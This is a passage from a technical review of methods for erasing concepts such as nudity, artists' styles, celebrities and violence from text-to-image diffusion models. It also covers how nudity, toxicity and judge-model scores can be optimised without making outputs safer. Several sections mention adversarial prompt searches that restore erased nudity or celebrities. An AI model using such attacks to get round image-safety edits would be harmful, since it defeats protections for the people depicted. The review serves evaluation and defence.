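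To erase a named artist's style, "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" adjusts only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, in a variant it calls ESD-x. This choice reflects the target, because people who imitate an artist usually put the artist's name in the prompt, and other painters' styles should stay as they are. Adjusting the other layers instead to erase Van Gogh also removed aspects of his style from the model's imitations of other artists.

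ESD-u, the variant used for nudity, leaves the cross-attention layers alone and adjusts the rest, because nudity was meant to disappear "especially in cases when nudity is *not* mentioned in the prompt". Many of the I2P test prompts do not mention nudity. At $\eta = 3$, ESD-u reduced the share of inappropriate images from I2P's sexual prompts from 35% to 12%, while ESD-x reduced it only to 23%.

This is direct evidence that the benchmark harm influences how researchers build their methods. The two variants have the same training target, and the researchers explain that they changed different layers because the target concepts behave differently. This is better evidence than a similarity between a method and its test, which could be a coincidence.

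But the reason for choosing ESD-u was not specific to nudity. Blood can also appear in a picture whose prompt never mentions it, so the same reasoning would favour ESD-u for violence. The choice of target affected where the equation was applied, not its form.

### What ESD achieved on its three kinds of target

On the I2P prompts, the number of images in which NudeNet found exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134 with ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, a reduction of 83%. Gandikota and colleagues then tried stronger settings and measured the damage to ordinary pictures, using 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object and an automatic classifier:

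| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Most of the benefit came at the weakest setting. Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removed about 70 more of the original 796 images and made the damage to objects almost five times as large. The researchers concluded that the right strength depends on the application.

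*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that ESD-u reduced nudity on the I2P prompts by 64%, again measured with NudeNet. This differs by 19 percentage points from the earlier figure for the same method and prompts, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between methods.

In the ESD paper's study of artistic style, 13 people gave an average of about 170 ratings each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the artists' real works scored 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21 and real works by similar artists 3.16. Images generated after erasure with ESD-x scored 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion, the steering method from the previous section. The raters therefore judged the ESD-x images to be less like the artists' work than real works by similar artists were.

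The participants also rated imitations of artists whose styles the team had not erased from the model. These averaged 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion, so ESD-x did less damage to neighbouring styles. Thirteen people is a small sample, but the difference between 1.12 and 2.00 is much larger than the reported margins of error.

Objects were harder to erase. The team used ESD-u to erase ten classes, one at a time, and generated 500 images of each class. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely, but the classifier then recognised the other objects in only 49.4% of their images.

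Erasure was least effective for churches, which scored 54.2% afterward compared with 73.8% before. ESD sometimes removed only an object's most distinctive features, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes, and left the rest. A church is a large building with many parts, so removing the features that most distinguish it from other buildings can leave the building itself in place.

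### Steering away from a list of harms

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses the same difference between two noise predictions as ESD, but applies it while the model generates each picture and leaves the weights unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues compute three predictions at each step: one without a prompt, one for the user's prompt $p$ and one for a text $s$ that describes unwanted content. They combine them as follows:

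$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon(x_t, p) - \epsilon(x_t) - \gamma]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(x_t, s) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

The number $s_g$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Without $\gamma$, the first line is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The term $\gamma$ pushes the picture away from the unwanted content, and $\mu$ sets the strength of that push for each value in the prediction. $\mu$ is zero where the predictions for the prompt and the unwanted text differ by more than a threshold, so SLD changes only the parts of the picture that seem to be heading towards the unwanted content.

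The text $s$ is the team's list of 20 terms, which includes "illegal activity" as well as "nudity". Adding a harm to SLD only requires adding a word to the list. The mathematics is the same whether or not the word names something with a recognisable appearance, and SLD relies entirely on what the model has learned to associate with the word.

Schramowski and colleagues did consider context. They noted that a professional artist and a four-year-old child need different protection, so they offered four strength settings. The weakest can remove superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones add more clothing, such as a dress. An operator can choose a setting for each audience, but none of the settings accounts for consent.

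### Replacing the target with something harmless

ESD and SLD move a picture away from the target without specifying what should replace it. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Ablation at about the same time as ESD. This method requires the user to name a replacement, called an anchor concept. Grumpy Cat becomes any cat, R2D2 becomes any robot, and a Van Gogh becomes an ordinary painting.

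To remove Grumpy Cat, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions and trained the model to treat the new caption like the old one. With $a$ for the anchor and $c$ for the target, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert\,\right]$$

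$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and denoising steps, and $w_t$ weights each step. The program holds the anchor's prediction fixed, so training moves the target towards the anchor. Training took about five minutes per concept.

The method works for Grumpy Cat because the anchor keeps everything acceptable about the target. It is still a cat, and the user presumably doesn't mind cats. Kumari and colleagues also tried a more specific anchor, the British Shorthair, and a more general one, the cat family Felidae, and both worked well. The method removed Van Gogh less completely. The edited model could still produce *The Starry Night* from the words "starry night painting" without his name, so the researchers had to erase that phrase separately.

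A harmful concept may have no obvious replacement. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, point out that someone who wants to remove the red from a red apple can make the apple green, but that removing "red" in general has no clear meaning. They see the same ambiguity in nudity, violence and particular artists' styles.

The choice of substitute also affects how much erasure damages other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven possible substitutes for each of five objects. For the English springer, a dog breed, these included a synonym, another breed, the general word "dog", unrelated objects and an empty prompt. Synonyms did little damage to other concepts but failed to erase the target. An empty prompt did about as much damage as an unrelated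 object. The best substitutes were closely related concepts, such as another spaniel for the springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

Bui and colleagues then built a method that searches for a good substitute automatically. Their comparison used 25 objects that an existing image classifier could recognise, in five groups of near relatives. It is less clear what counts as a near relative of nudity. Swimwear and medical illustrations might both qualify, but they are acceptable for different reasons.

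### Solving for new weights in one step

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from the second paper by Gandikota and colleagues, replaces the target without training. The cross-attention layers multiply each word's numerical representation by a matrix of weights $W$, and UCE calculates a new matrix directly. Writing $e$ for a word's representation, the method minimises

$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert W e_c - W^{\text{old}} e_a \rVert^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \lVert W e_p - W^{\text{old}} e_p \rVert^2$$

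The first sum makes each concept $c$ in the set to be edited, $E$, produce the output that its substitute $a$ used to produce. The second keeps the output unchanged for every concept $p$ in a set to be preserved, $P$. Because the expression is a sum of squares, setting its derivative to zero gives the best matrix in a single formula:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c \in E} W^{\text{old}} e_a e_c^{\top} + \sum_{p \in P} W^{\text{old}} e_p e_p^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c \in E} e_c e_c^{\top} + \sum_{p \in P} e_p e_p^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

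The calculation takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase styles and nudity and to reduce bias, for example by making the prompt "CEO" produce more images of women. They presented this breadth as the method's main advantage. It also counts against a strong version of the design claim, because they used one formula for three quite different problems.

What went into the formula still depended on the target concept. For an artist, the team replaced the name with "art", a harmless general category. For nudity, they used an empty prompt rather than a general category, and called the operation "moderation" instead of "erasing".

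UCE changes only the layers that process the prompt, so it works better on some targets than others. When the researchers erased objects that the test prompts mentioned by name, recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6% on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, and recognition of the other classes did not fall. In the same paper, UCE reduced nudity by 49% and ESD-u reduced it by 64%. The researchers expected this, because ESD-u changes the layers that act regardless of the prompt.

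The formula can take any number of names, but erasing too many concepts damages the model. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists at once. At 100, image quality was close to that of the original. At 500, it had collapsed, and the FID score, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, had risen from 14.49 to 72.40. Kim and Qi describe a later method, EMCID, that combines training with a direct calculation and can make more than 1,000 changes at once.

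### Erasing one hundred celebrities

MACE (mass concept erasure) shows how a test on celebrities can influence the details of a method. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted it to erase up to 100 people at once while leaving others with similar names alone. For example, a model with Bill Clinton erased should still be able to draw Bill Murray.

The words in a prompt share information. When the researchers blanked out the word "puppy" in a prompt, the remaining words were still enough to produce a puppy. The method therefore adjusts the surrounding words first, with a calculation much like UCE's. For each person the researchers want to remove, the aim is for these words to behave as if the prompt said "a person" instead.

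The next step suppresses the name itself. The original model generates eight images of the target, and an automatic tool marks the region of each image that contains it. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

where $S$ contains the words of the target phrase, and $A^{i}_{t,l}$ records how strongly word $i$ affects each location in the image, at step $t$ and layer $l$. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies the two location by location. The result is small if the name no longer affects the region where the person used to appear. MACE trains a small add-on to the weights for each concept and merges the add-ons with another direct calculation.

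Lu and colleagues chose the timing of this training to suit celebrity portraits. Early in denoising, a portrait is only a vague face that could become anyone, and the identity appears later. They therefore concentrated the training on later steps, so that erasing one celebrity named Bill would not damage the outline shared by all celebrities with that name. They report that this helps most when many targets have overlapping names and adds little otherwise.

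They measured its effect by erasing 100 celebrities with and without the special timing:

| Model | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| MACE without the special timing | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The timing greatly affected the method's performance on this test. It shows a benchmark influencing a design more clearly than UCE's general formula does, because the researchers solved a problem that arises with named people and said that the solution mattered less elsewhere.

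The experiment used only celebrities whose generated portraits GIPHY's Celebrity Detector recognised more than 99% of the time, 100 to erase and 100 to keep. This makes the scores easy to interpret, but it leaves out people whom the image model draws less reliably.

When the target is nudity, ESD-u works better than ESD-x, but MACE shows that a method can also succeed by adjusting only the layers that read the prompt. Lu and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. They found 743 in the original model's images, 315 in ESD-x's and 123 in ESD-u's, which supports the ESD team's choice of layers. MACE's images had only 111, after erasing four words, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and replacing them with "a person wearing clothes".

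### What each method needs to know

Researchers still use these designs. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, includes ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE. *Empty SPACE* (2026) introduces a method that, like UCE, replaces one concept with another. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline because it works on several kinds of image generator, and excludes MACE because it depends on the denoising process.

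The methods need different information about the target:

| Method | Name | Substitute | Images | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | A word or list of words | None | None | None |
| ESD | Yes | None | The model generates them from the name | None |
| Concept Ablation | Yes | Yes | About 1,000 images of the substitute, which the model generates | None |
| UCE | Yes | Yes, but it can be an empty prompt | None | None |
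| MACE | Yes | Yes | Eight images of each target, which the model generates | A mask around the target |

All five methods need a name for the target concept. This may have more to do with the image generator than with the benchmark harm, since people control a text-to-image model with words, and a researcher working on any harm would probably start with them. The requirements in the other columns vary more, which suggests a developer could drop one that didn't suit a new harm.

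The requirement that the target occupy a distinct region of the image is probably the most flexible. A painter's style covers the whole canvas, unlike a celebrity's face, which has an outline. Lu and colleagues still used MACE to erase 100 styles, and of the methods they compared, it best balanced removing those styles with keeping 100 others.

Kim and colleagues tried to make erasure depend less on the name of a concept. Their method, Human Feedback Inversion, starts with images generated from simple prompts that contain a word such as "nudity" or "bleeding". People label the images as harmful or harmless, or rank them if the boundary is unclear, as with an artist's style. The method trains a small model to predict these judgements, then uses the 50 highest-scoring images to create an artificial word that represents what people objected to. An erasure method can then remove this artificial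 word instead of the original one.

This approach helps when people's judgement and the dictionary word may differ, as with nudity in a famous painting. It still requires an ordinary word to produce the first images and people who can recognise the harm by looking at a picture.

### Illegal activity and deception

"Illegal activity" formally meets the requirement for a name, because the model will make some prediction for these words and SLD and ESD can steer away from it. When Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on SLD's whole list, the share of flagged images from I2P's illegal-activity prompts fell from 34% to 22%. But, as with hate, the detectors could not identify whether an image showed illegal activity.

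A photograph of a cannabis shop could look the same in Toronto, where the shop may be legal, and in Singapore, where it would not be. A man climbing through a window may be a burglar or may have locked himself out. The model can learn what people tend to photograph and caption as crime, so erasing "illegal activity" would probably remove some handcuffs, drugs and masked men. The erasure would also remove them from pictures of a play or a police training course, and would miss a fraud that looks like two people signing a contract.

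The other requirements are harder to meet. "Legal activity" covers almost everything people do, so it is not a useful substitute for "illegal activity". An empty prompt would satisfy UCE's formula but would not identify which part of the picture to change. MACE's masking tool could outline a weapon or a bag of powder, but neither is illegal everywhere, and an image of a forged signature may have no region that makes it a forgery.

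Narrower targets might work better. Kumari and colleagues removed the combination "kids with guns" from an image model but kept children and guns as separate subjects. When prompted for the combination, the edited model drew only children. An erasure method may therefore remove a harm whose parts are each acceptable, provided the combination is visible in the picture.

Deception lacks that kind of visible combination. None of these papers tests it, so any comparison has to rest on their formulas. Suppose that $x$ is a sentence instead of an image and $c$ is the label "deceptive". Whether the label applies depends on what the speaker believes, which we can call $u$. The probability in ESD's formula then averages over the possible beliefs:

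$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_u P(c \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

The average is the same for everyone who produces the sentence, so dividing by it would make the sentence equally unlikely from a liar and from someone who repeats a false report in good faith. A larger $\eta$ would suppress the sentence more strongly in both cases without distinguishing between them.

To write a truthful substitute for a lie as training data, a developer would need to know what the model believes. People rating the outputs, as in Kim and colleagues' method, would need to know this too. They would have to get that information from outside the sentence itself, such as from the surrounding conversation or the model's internal activations.

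## What happens when a detector's score becomes the goal

Researchers who erase nudity from image generators usually measure the result with NudeNet, a nudity detector. A lower count of detections looks like progress, so developers have a reason to prefer whichever version of a method produces it. This does little damage if the count closely follows the harm, but otherwise developers can lower the count without making the images any safer. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

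### How NudeNet produces a score

NudeNet searches a picture for parts of the body, names each one it finds and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers then choose which body parts to count, $K$, and how confident the program must be, $\tau$. The usual score is a total:

$$N = \sum_{i} \sum_{k \in K} n_{ik}(\tau)$$

Here $n_{ik}(\tau)$ is the number of times NudeNet finds part $k$ in image $i$ with a confidence of at least $\tau$. One image can add several detections to the total. Some teams count images instead, so each adds at most one.

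Three papers from 2026 use thresholds of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduces the EBSG method and sets the threshold at 0.8, above NudeNet's default, to reduce false alarms.

Papers also differ in which body parts they count. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts breasts and genitalia of either sex, buttocks and the anus, and calls this the common setting. *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts armpits, bellies and feet. Differences like these may help explain why two papers reported such different reductions for ESD-u on the same prompts.

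### What a total can hide

Wang and colleagues published the count for each body part, which makes it possible to see what a total consists of. They generated images from the 931 I2P prompts labelled as sexual and used a threshold of 0.6. The table shows their results for the original model, for UCE, which edits the model's weights, and for the medium setting of SLD, which steers the model during generation:

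| Body part | Original model | UCE | SLD, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 485 | 104 | 346 |
| Belly | 195 | 162 | 157 |
| Feet | 31 | 22 | 16 |
| Male breasts | 28 | 13 | 24 |
| Female breasts | 283 | 303 | 180 |
| Buttocks | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Genitalia | 3 | 22 | 6 |
| Anus | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,042** | **646** | **744** |

Armpits and bellies make up 680 of the original model's 1,042 detections, or 65%, so most of this "nudity" score comes from body parts that people show at the beach or the gym.

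With UCE, the total number of nudity detections falls by 396, or 38%, but armpits account for 381 of that drop. Detections of the parts that most people would call explicit (female breasts, buttocks, genitalia and the anus) rise from 303 to 345, and those of female breasts alone rise from 283 to 303.

UCE also does better than SLD on the total. SLD does better when only the explicit parts are counted, because it reduced them to 201. Ten people who rated the methods' results also scored SLD higher for erasure, giving it 734 points out of 1,000 and UCE 646. Their ratings only loosely support the narrower count, because they covered cartoon characters, artistic styles and violence as well as nudity.

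These figures provide little evidence about how UCE performs on the models it was designed for. Wang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of UCE on Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. The rise from 283 to 303 is also small and may be due to chance, so the evidence that UCE failed to reduce explicit nudity in this experiment is stronger than the evidence that UCE increased it.

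ScaleErasure, the team's own method, ranked first on both measures, with the lowest total, 182, and the fewest explicit detections, 46. But the method needs a list of things unrelated to nudity, such as "sky" and "tree", and three alternative lists gave totals of 129, 203 and 214. A gap of 50 between its total and a rival's might therefore be due only to the choice of words.

If the total includes bellies and armpits, a developer who wanted to reduce it could lower it more by adding sleeves than by covering breasts. Counting bellies and armpits can still be reasonable, because they often appear with undressed bodies and the operator of a children's app may want fewer of them.

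### Missed nudity and false alarms

A detector can miss nudity or flag pictures that contain none. Recall is the share of nude pictures it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Liu and colleagues measured both on three collections, each with equal numbers of nude and other pictures: images from NudeNet's own dataset, images from Stable Diffusion's training data and images that Stable Diffusion had generated. They also tested the broader detector Q16:

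| Collection | NudeNet precision | NudeNet recall | Q16 precision | Q16 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's dataset | 99% | 50% | 69% | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion's training data | 99% | 51% | 87% | 23% |
| Generated images | 100% | 57% | 88% | 6% |

NudeNet was almost always right when it flagged a picture, but it missed 43% of the generated nudes and half of the nudes from its own dataset. Q16 missed nearly all of the generated nudes.

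Xiang and colleagues found the opposite problem with NudeNet. They tested their own method, VisualErase, with an attack that searches for wording to bring nudity back. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 test cases, but the team applied a stricter test and found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. NudeNet had flagged blurred areas, bare male chests, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets.

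The stricter test uses LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether explicit anatomy is recognisable and whether the picture as a whole shows a nude. A picture counts as explicit only if both answers are a clear yes and either the first is especially strong or NudeNet's confidence is at least 0.70. On 83 pictures that people had labelled, the test found 15 of the 19 explicit ones and raised no false alarms. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same pictures, so it may do worse on new ones. They also count strong blurring as successful erasure, which favours a method that sometimes blurs bodies instead of dressing them.

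The two audits are compatible because they used different pictures. Liu and colleagues used nude and ordinary pictures that were mostly easy for a person to tell apart. Xiang and colleagues examined the output of a model that had learned to hide nudity while an attack tried to expose it. Such a model produces many pictures that come close to nudity, and if none of its pictures shows actual nudity, every flag is a false alarm.

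### Why false alarms matter more as methods improve

Missed pictures and false alarms affect the erasure proportion differently. Suppose that a share $p$ of the images really show nudity, that the detector finds a share $r$ of them, and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The share it flags is

$$q = rp + f(1 - p)$$

Suppose a detector has a recall of 57% and no false alarms. If an erasure method reduces real nudity from 80% of images to 20%, the flagged share falls from 45.6% to 11.4%. The real and measured reductions are both 75%, because this example assumes the detector misses the same proportion of nude images before and after erasure. That assumption may fail if the method leaves distorted or half-covered bodies.

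False alarms do not cancel out, because $q$ equals $f$ when $p$ reaches zero, so even a perfect method appears to leave some nudity behind. In Xiang and colleagues' test, NudeNet flagged 100% of the original model's cases and 30.5% of VisualErase's, an apparent reduction of about 70%. Under the stricter test, the figures were 39.8% and 0%, a reduction of 100%.

Q16 had the same problem in the first experiments on SLD. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that its false-alarm rate was about the same as the share of images it still flagged under SLD's strongest setting. This suggests that Q16's flags could no longer show whether any harmful images were left, though taken literally it would mean that none were. A developer who then reduced the share of flagged images from 9% to 5% might only be teaching the model to avoid harmless images that Q16 flags by mistake.

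The detectors for other target concepts make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that the standard object classifier missed 30% of the parachutes and 24% of the churches in Stable Diffusion images. The Van Gogh classifier worked well on WikiArt, the collection it was trained on, but much worse on other pictures.

Three attacks had supposedly recovered Taylor Swift from VisualErase in eight images. Xiang and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that none showed her, but still reported the uncorrected rates. They abandoned the score for tench because the classifier kept identifying tench in fishing scenes, blurred objects and other kinds of fish.

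### When a nude is a work of art

NudeNet can also recognise a nude correctly but wrongly label the picture unsafe. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed. It used a version of NudeNet that labels a whole picture safe or unsafe, not the body-part detector that erasure researchers use.

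One classifier labelled 34.7% of the removed artworks unsafe, along with 8.0% of 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 95.8% of about 3,000 pornographic images. The classifier from the dating app Bumble labelled fewer of the removed artworks unsafe, 21.5%, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems to have been more permissive in general rather than better at recognising art. All three classifiers agreed on only 60 of the 143 works, calling 5 unsafe and 55 safe.

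Riccio and colleagues treat every artwork as safe, so they count each flagged artwork as an error. People who run a platform for children might disagree. But if a detector cannot tell artistic nudes from unsafe images, an erasure method scores no better for keeping a Renaissance nude, and a developer who relies on that score has no reason to try to keep it.

NudeNet's errors were also uneven. Among WikiArt's nudes from 2000 onwards, it flagged 7.9% of those showing women and 1.0% of those showing men. A method tuned to NudeNet could therefore restrict pictures of women more than pictures of men, although Riccio and colleagues did not test erasure methods.

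### Detectors inside the methods

A detector influences a method more directly when developers use it to build the method as well as to test it. To train VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues needed pairs of pictures, one with the target concept and one without. For nudity, they used NudeNet to mark where an editing program should add clothing. For Taylor Swift, they used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to find her face, replaced the face, and checked that the same detector no longer recognised her in any of 300 edited pictures. They later used that detector to score the finished model.

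This is a practical way to produce training data, and the team also checked that the faces looked natural. Its weakness is that the training and the test can both miss the same resemblance. If the detector fails to recognise Swift in profile, for example, an edited picture could still resemble her from the side, and the final score would not reflect it.

Another example from the EBSG experiments is SGF, a method that steers generation away from unsafe pictures. The EBSG paper describes SGF's additional steps as "NudeNet-routed", meaning that the detector helps direct them. SGF also had the lowest NudeNet scores on all four sets of nudity prompts. The detector's role may have given SGF an advantage, but it is evidently not enough to get the lowest scores, since Safe Denoiser, a related method with the same kind of routing, did much worse.

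None of these cases proves that a developer exploited a detector's mistakes. UCE's result on Infinity-2B cannot be an example, because UCE calculates its edit from words without using NudeNet; the score was just a poor measure in that case. Research on toxic text provides a clearer example of a score that researchers both measured and optimised.

### The earlier case of toxicity scores

Around 2020, researchers who wanted language models to produce less abusive text usually measured the abuse with Perspective, a service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to consider a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

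Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) turned this score into a benchmark in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web as prompts and had language models continue each one 25 times. They then measured the highest Perspective score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

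RealToxicityPrompts compared several ways to "detoxify" a model. One of the more effective was to continue its training on web documents with very low Perspective scores. The paper therefore used Perspective both to select the training text and to evaluate the result.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that fairly simple methods could greatly improve benchmark scores. These methods filtered the training data, filtered the outputs or steered the model as it generated text. But human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification. This is consistent with the formula for false alarms, since mistakes make up a larger share of what the detector still flags once a method has removed most of the toxic text.

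Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, a decline that the toxicity score does not measure. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result. Detoxification worsened models' predictions of African American English more than their predictions of white-aligned English. It also damaged their handling of text that mentioned minority identities.

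Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the data the methods learned from. In toxicity datasets, the names of minority groups and features of African American English often occur in text labelled toxic, even though neither is toxic in itself. Methods trained on these labels therefore made models avoid the names and the dialect as well as the abuse. A model that never mentioned gay people would get a slightly better toxicity score but would be much less useful to a gay user who wanted to talk about a wedding.

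Jigsaw has announced that it will close Perspective at the end of 2026. Researchers will then be unable to rerun the old benchmark with its original scorer, which is another risk of relying on one company's service for a field's standard measure.

Image researchers could learn from the history of toxicity scores and check which harmless pictures a model can no longer generate, and whom those pictures show. The usual tests on ordinary prompts would probably not reveal these losses, because few of those prompts involve art nudes, breastfeeding or medical examinations.

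### Replacing detectors with vision-language judges

Researchers have begun to replace fixed detectors with vision-language models, such as the question-answering model in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. They can also use these models to check whether the picture still shows what the user wanted, which they cannot do with NudeNet.

The EBSG team used a model called Qwen3-VL-8B and gave it four possible labels. For nudity, "not relevant" means that the picture contains no person, "safe" means a covered person, "partial" means some exposure, and "full" means explicit nudity. The team counts "safe" and "partial" as successes. They then scored the same images with NudeNet, which makes it possible to see how the choice of judge affects the ranking. These are the results for 79 prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell:

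| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Judge: full nudity | Judge: no person | Judge: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| ESD | 35.4% | 13.9% | 7.6% | 78.5% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 84.8% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE, a later method that, like UCE, edits weights directly, shows the largest change. NudeNet flagged far fewer of RECE's images than ESD's, but the judge gave RECE a much lower success rate because almost half of its images contained no person.

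This is a good reason to reject the NudeNet ranking if the aim is a useful image generator. If the aim is only to prevent nudity, RECE also did best according to the judge, with no fully nude images. The ranking therefore changed partly because the definition of success changed, and only partly because recognition improved.

On all four sets of nudity prompts, SGF ranked first under NudeNet and EBSG ranked first under the judge. On the P4DN set, NudeNet flagged 6.0% of SGF's images, while the judge labelled 25.8% fully nude. Different definitions of nudity explain some of the disagreement about EBSG. The judge's instructions list a person who is "topless but wearing bottoms" as partial nudity, so such a picture can count as a success. NudeNet would ideally flag the same picture, and Xiang and colleagues would count it as a failure if it showed a woman's breasts.

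The Q16 and judge results differed even more for self-harm. Of the methods the EBSG team scored with Q16, the strongest setting of SLD had the fewest flagged images, 13.3%, compared with 81.7% for the original model. But the same SLD images had a success rate of 5.0% under the judge, the lowest in the comparison and below the original model's 43.3%. EBSG did poorly under Q16, with 55.0% of its images flagged, but its success rate under the judge was 58.3%, the highest of the methods scored with both.

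Xiang and colleagues' results also depend on which test is used. On an attack that reconstructs nudity without using text, SalUn had the second-lowest recovery rate of the nine methods tested when measured with NudeNet (73.7%), but under the stricter test its rate was tied for the highest (47.5%). VisualErase had the lowest rate under both tests. On the attack behind the 36 false alarms, however, three other methods would have ranked ahead of VisualErase if only NudeNet had been used, while none did better under the stricter test.

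In both papers, the new judge improved the standing of the researchers' own method. The new judges may still be accurate, and both teams published the NudeNet results alongside their preferred ones, but the strongest evidence for changing the ranking comes from people who benefited from the change. An independent team could settle the matter by having people label a sample of images from every method without knowing which method produced each image.

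The EBSG team compared its judge with twenty volunteers, who labelled 400 images of eight kinds of harm. The researchers kept the 328 images that had at least three votes. The judge matched the majority's exact label on 62.2% of them, or 82.6% if "safe" and "partial" count as the same answer. It found 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it gave that label to 85 images, so more than 60% of its "full violation" labels were false alarms by the volunteers' standard.

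Developers can tune a method to a judge as easily as to a detector. With Qwen as the judge, EBSG averaged a 66.0% success rate when it used one group of settings for all seven I2P categories, and 73.6% when it used separate settings for each. The strongest rival scored 64.8%, so tuning accounts for most of EBSG's final lead. Some of that improvement may be real, but Qwen misjudges one image in six, so some of it may come from Qwen's mistakes.

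The judge was also least reliable where fixed detectors are weakest. With "safe" and "partial" merged into one label, it agreed with people on 93.0% of sexual images and 90.0% of violent ones, but on only 78.6% for hate and 70.0% for harassment. For harassment, the exact labels matched only 45.0% of the time. Harassment may be hard to judge from an image because whether a group is mocking someone or sharing a joke can depend on what happened before the picture was taken.

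## Tests on violence, horror, hate and images that harm only in context

A few teams have taken erasure methods designed on nudity and painters' styles and tested whether they fail on other harms in image generators, running the same method on several harms, mostly violence and horror. Many methods do worse on at least one new harm, but how much worse depends on the method. Violence is easier to erase than horror.

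### From Van Gogh to illegal activity

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced the S-GRACE method in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* and tested it on nine targets. Each round of S-GRACE searches for inputs that still make the partly edited model draw the target, then retrains the text encoder so that those inputs produce something similar but harmless. Four rounds take about four minutes.

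The team measured recovery with ordinary prompts and with three automated tests that look for wording that brings the target back. The recovery rate is the share of prompts for which a detector finds the target in the picture. These are the averages for four of the targets:

| Target | Original model | ESD | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 92.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nudity | 98.1% | 48.8% | 8.8% |
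| Violence | 85.4% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| Illegal activity | 76.9% | 67.7% | 50.7% |

Both methods did best on Van Gogh and second best on nudity, the two standard targets. The rows differ in several ways besides the harm, so this pattern supports the transfer claim less strongly than it seems to.

One factor is how often the original model produces the target. ESD appears to do slightly better on illegal activity than on violence, but the original model also produced illegal activity less often. Relative to the original rate, ESD reduced violence by 19% and illegal activity by only 12%. S-GRACE reduced Van Gogh by 100%, nudity by 91%, violence by 74% and illegal activity by 34%. The pattern therefore remains after adjusting for the original rate.

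The average for illegal activity also leaves out one of the automated tests, because Yin and colleagues did not have enough detail to reproduce it. S-GRACE withstood that test well on violence, which lowered its average there. Without the test, S-GRACE's recovery rates are 0%, 9.9%, 27.7% and 50.7%, and ESD's are 22.0%, 56.3%, 63.3% and 67.7%. The order stays the same for S-GRACE, but illegal activity is now clearly the hardest target for ESD.

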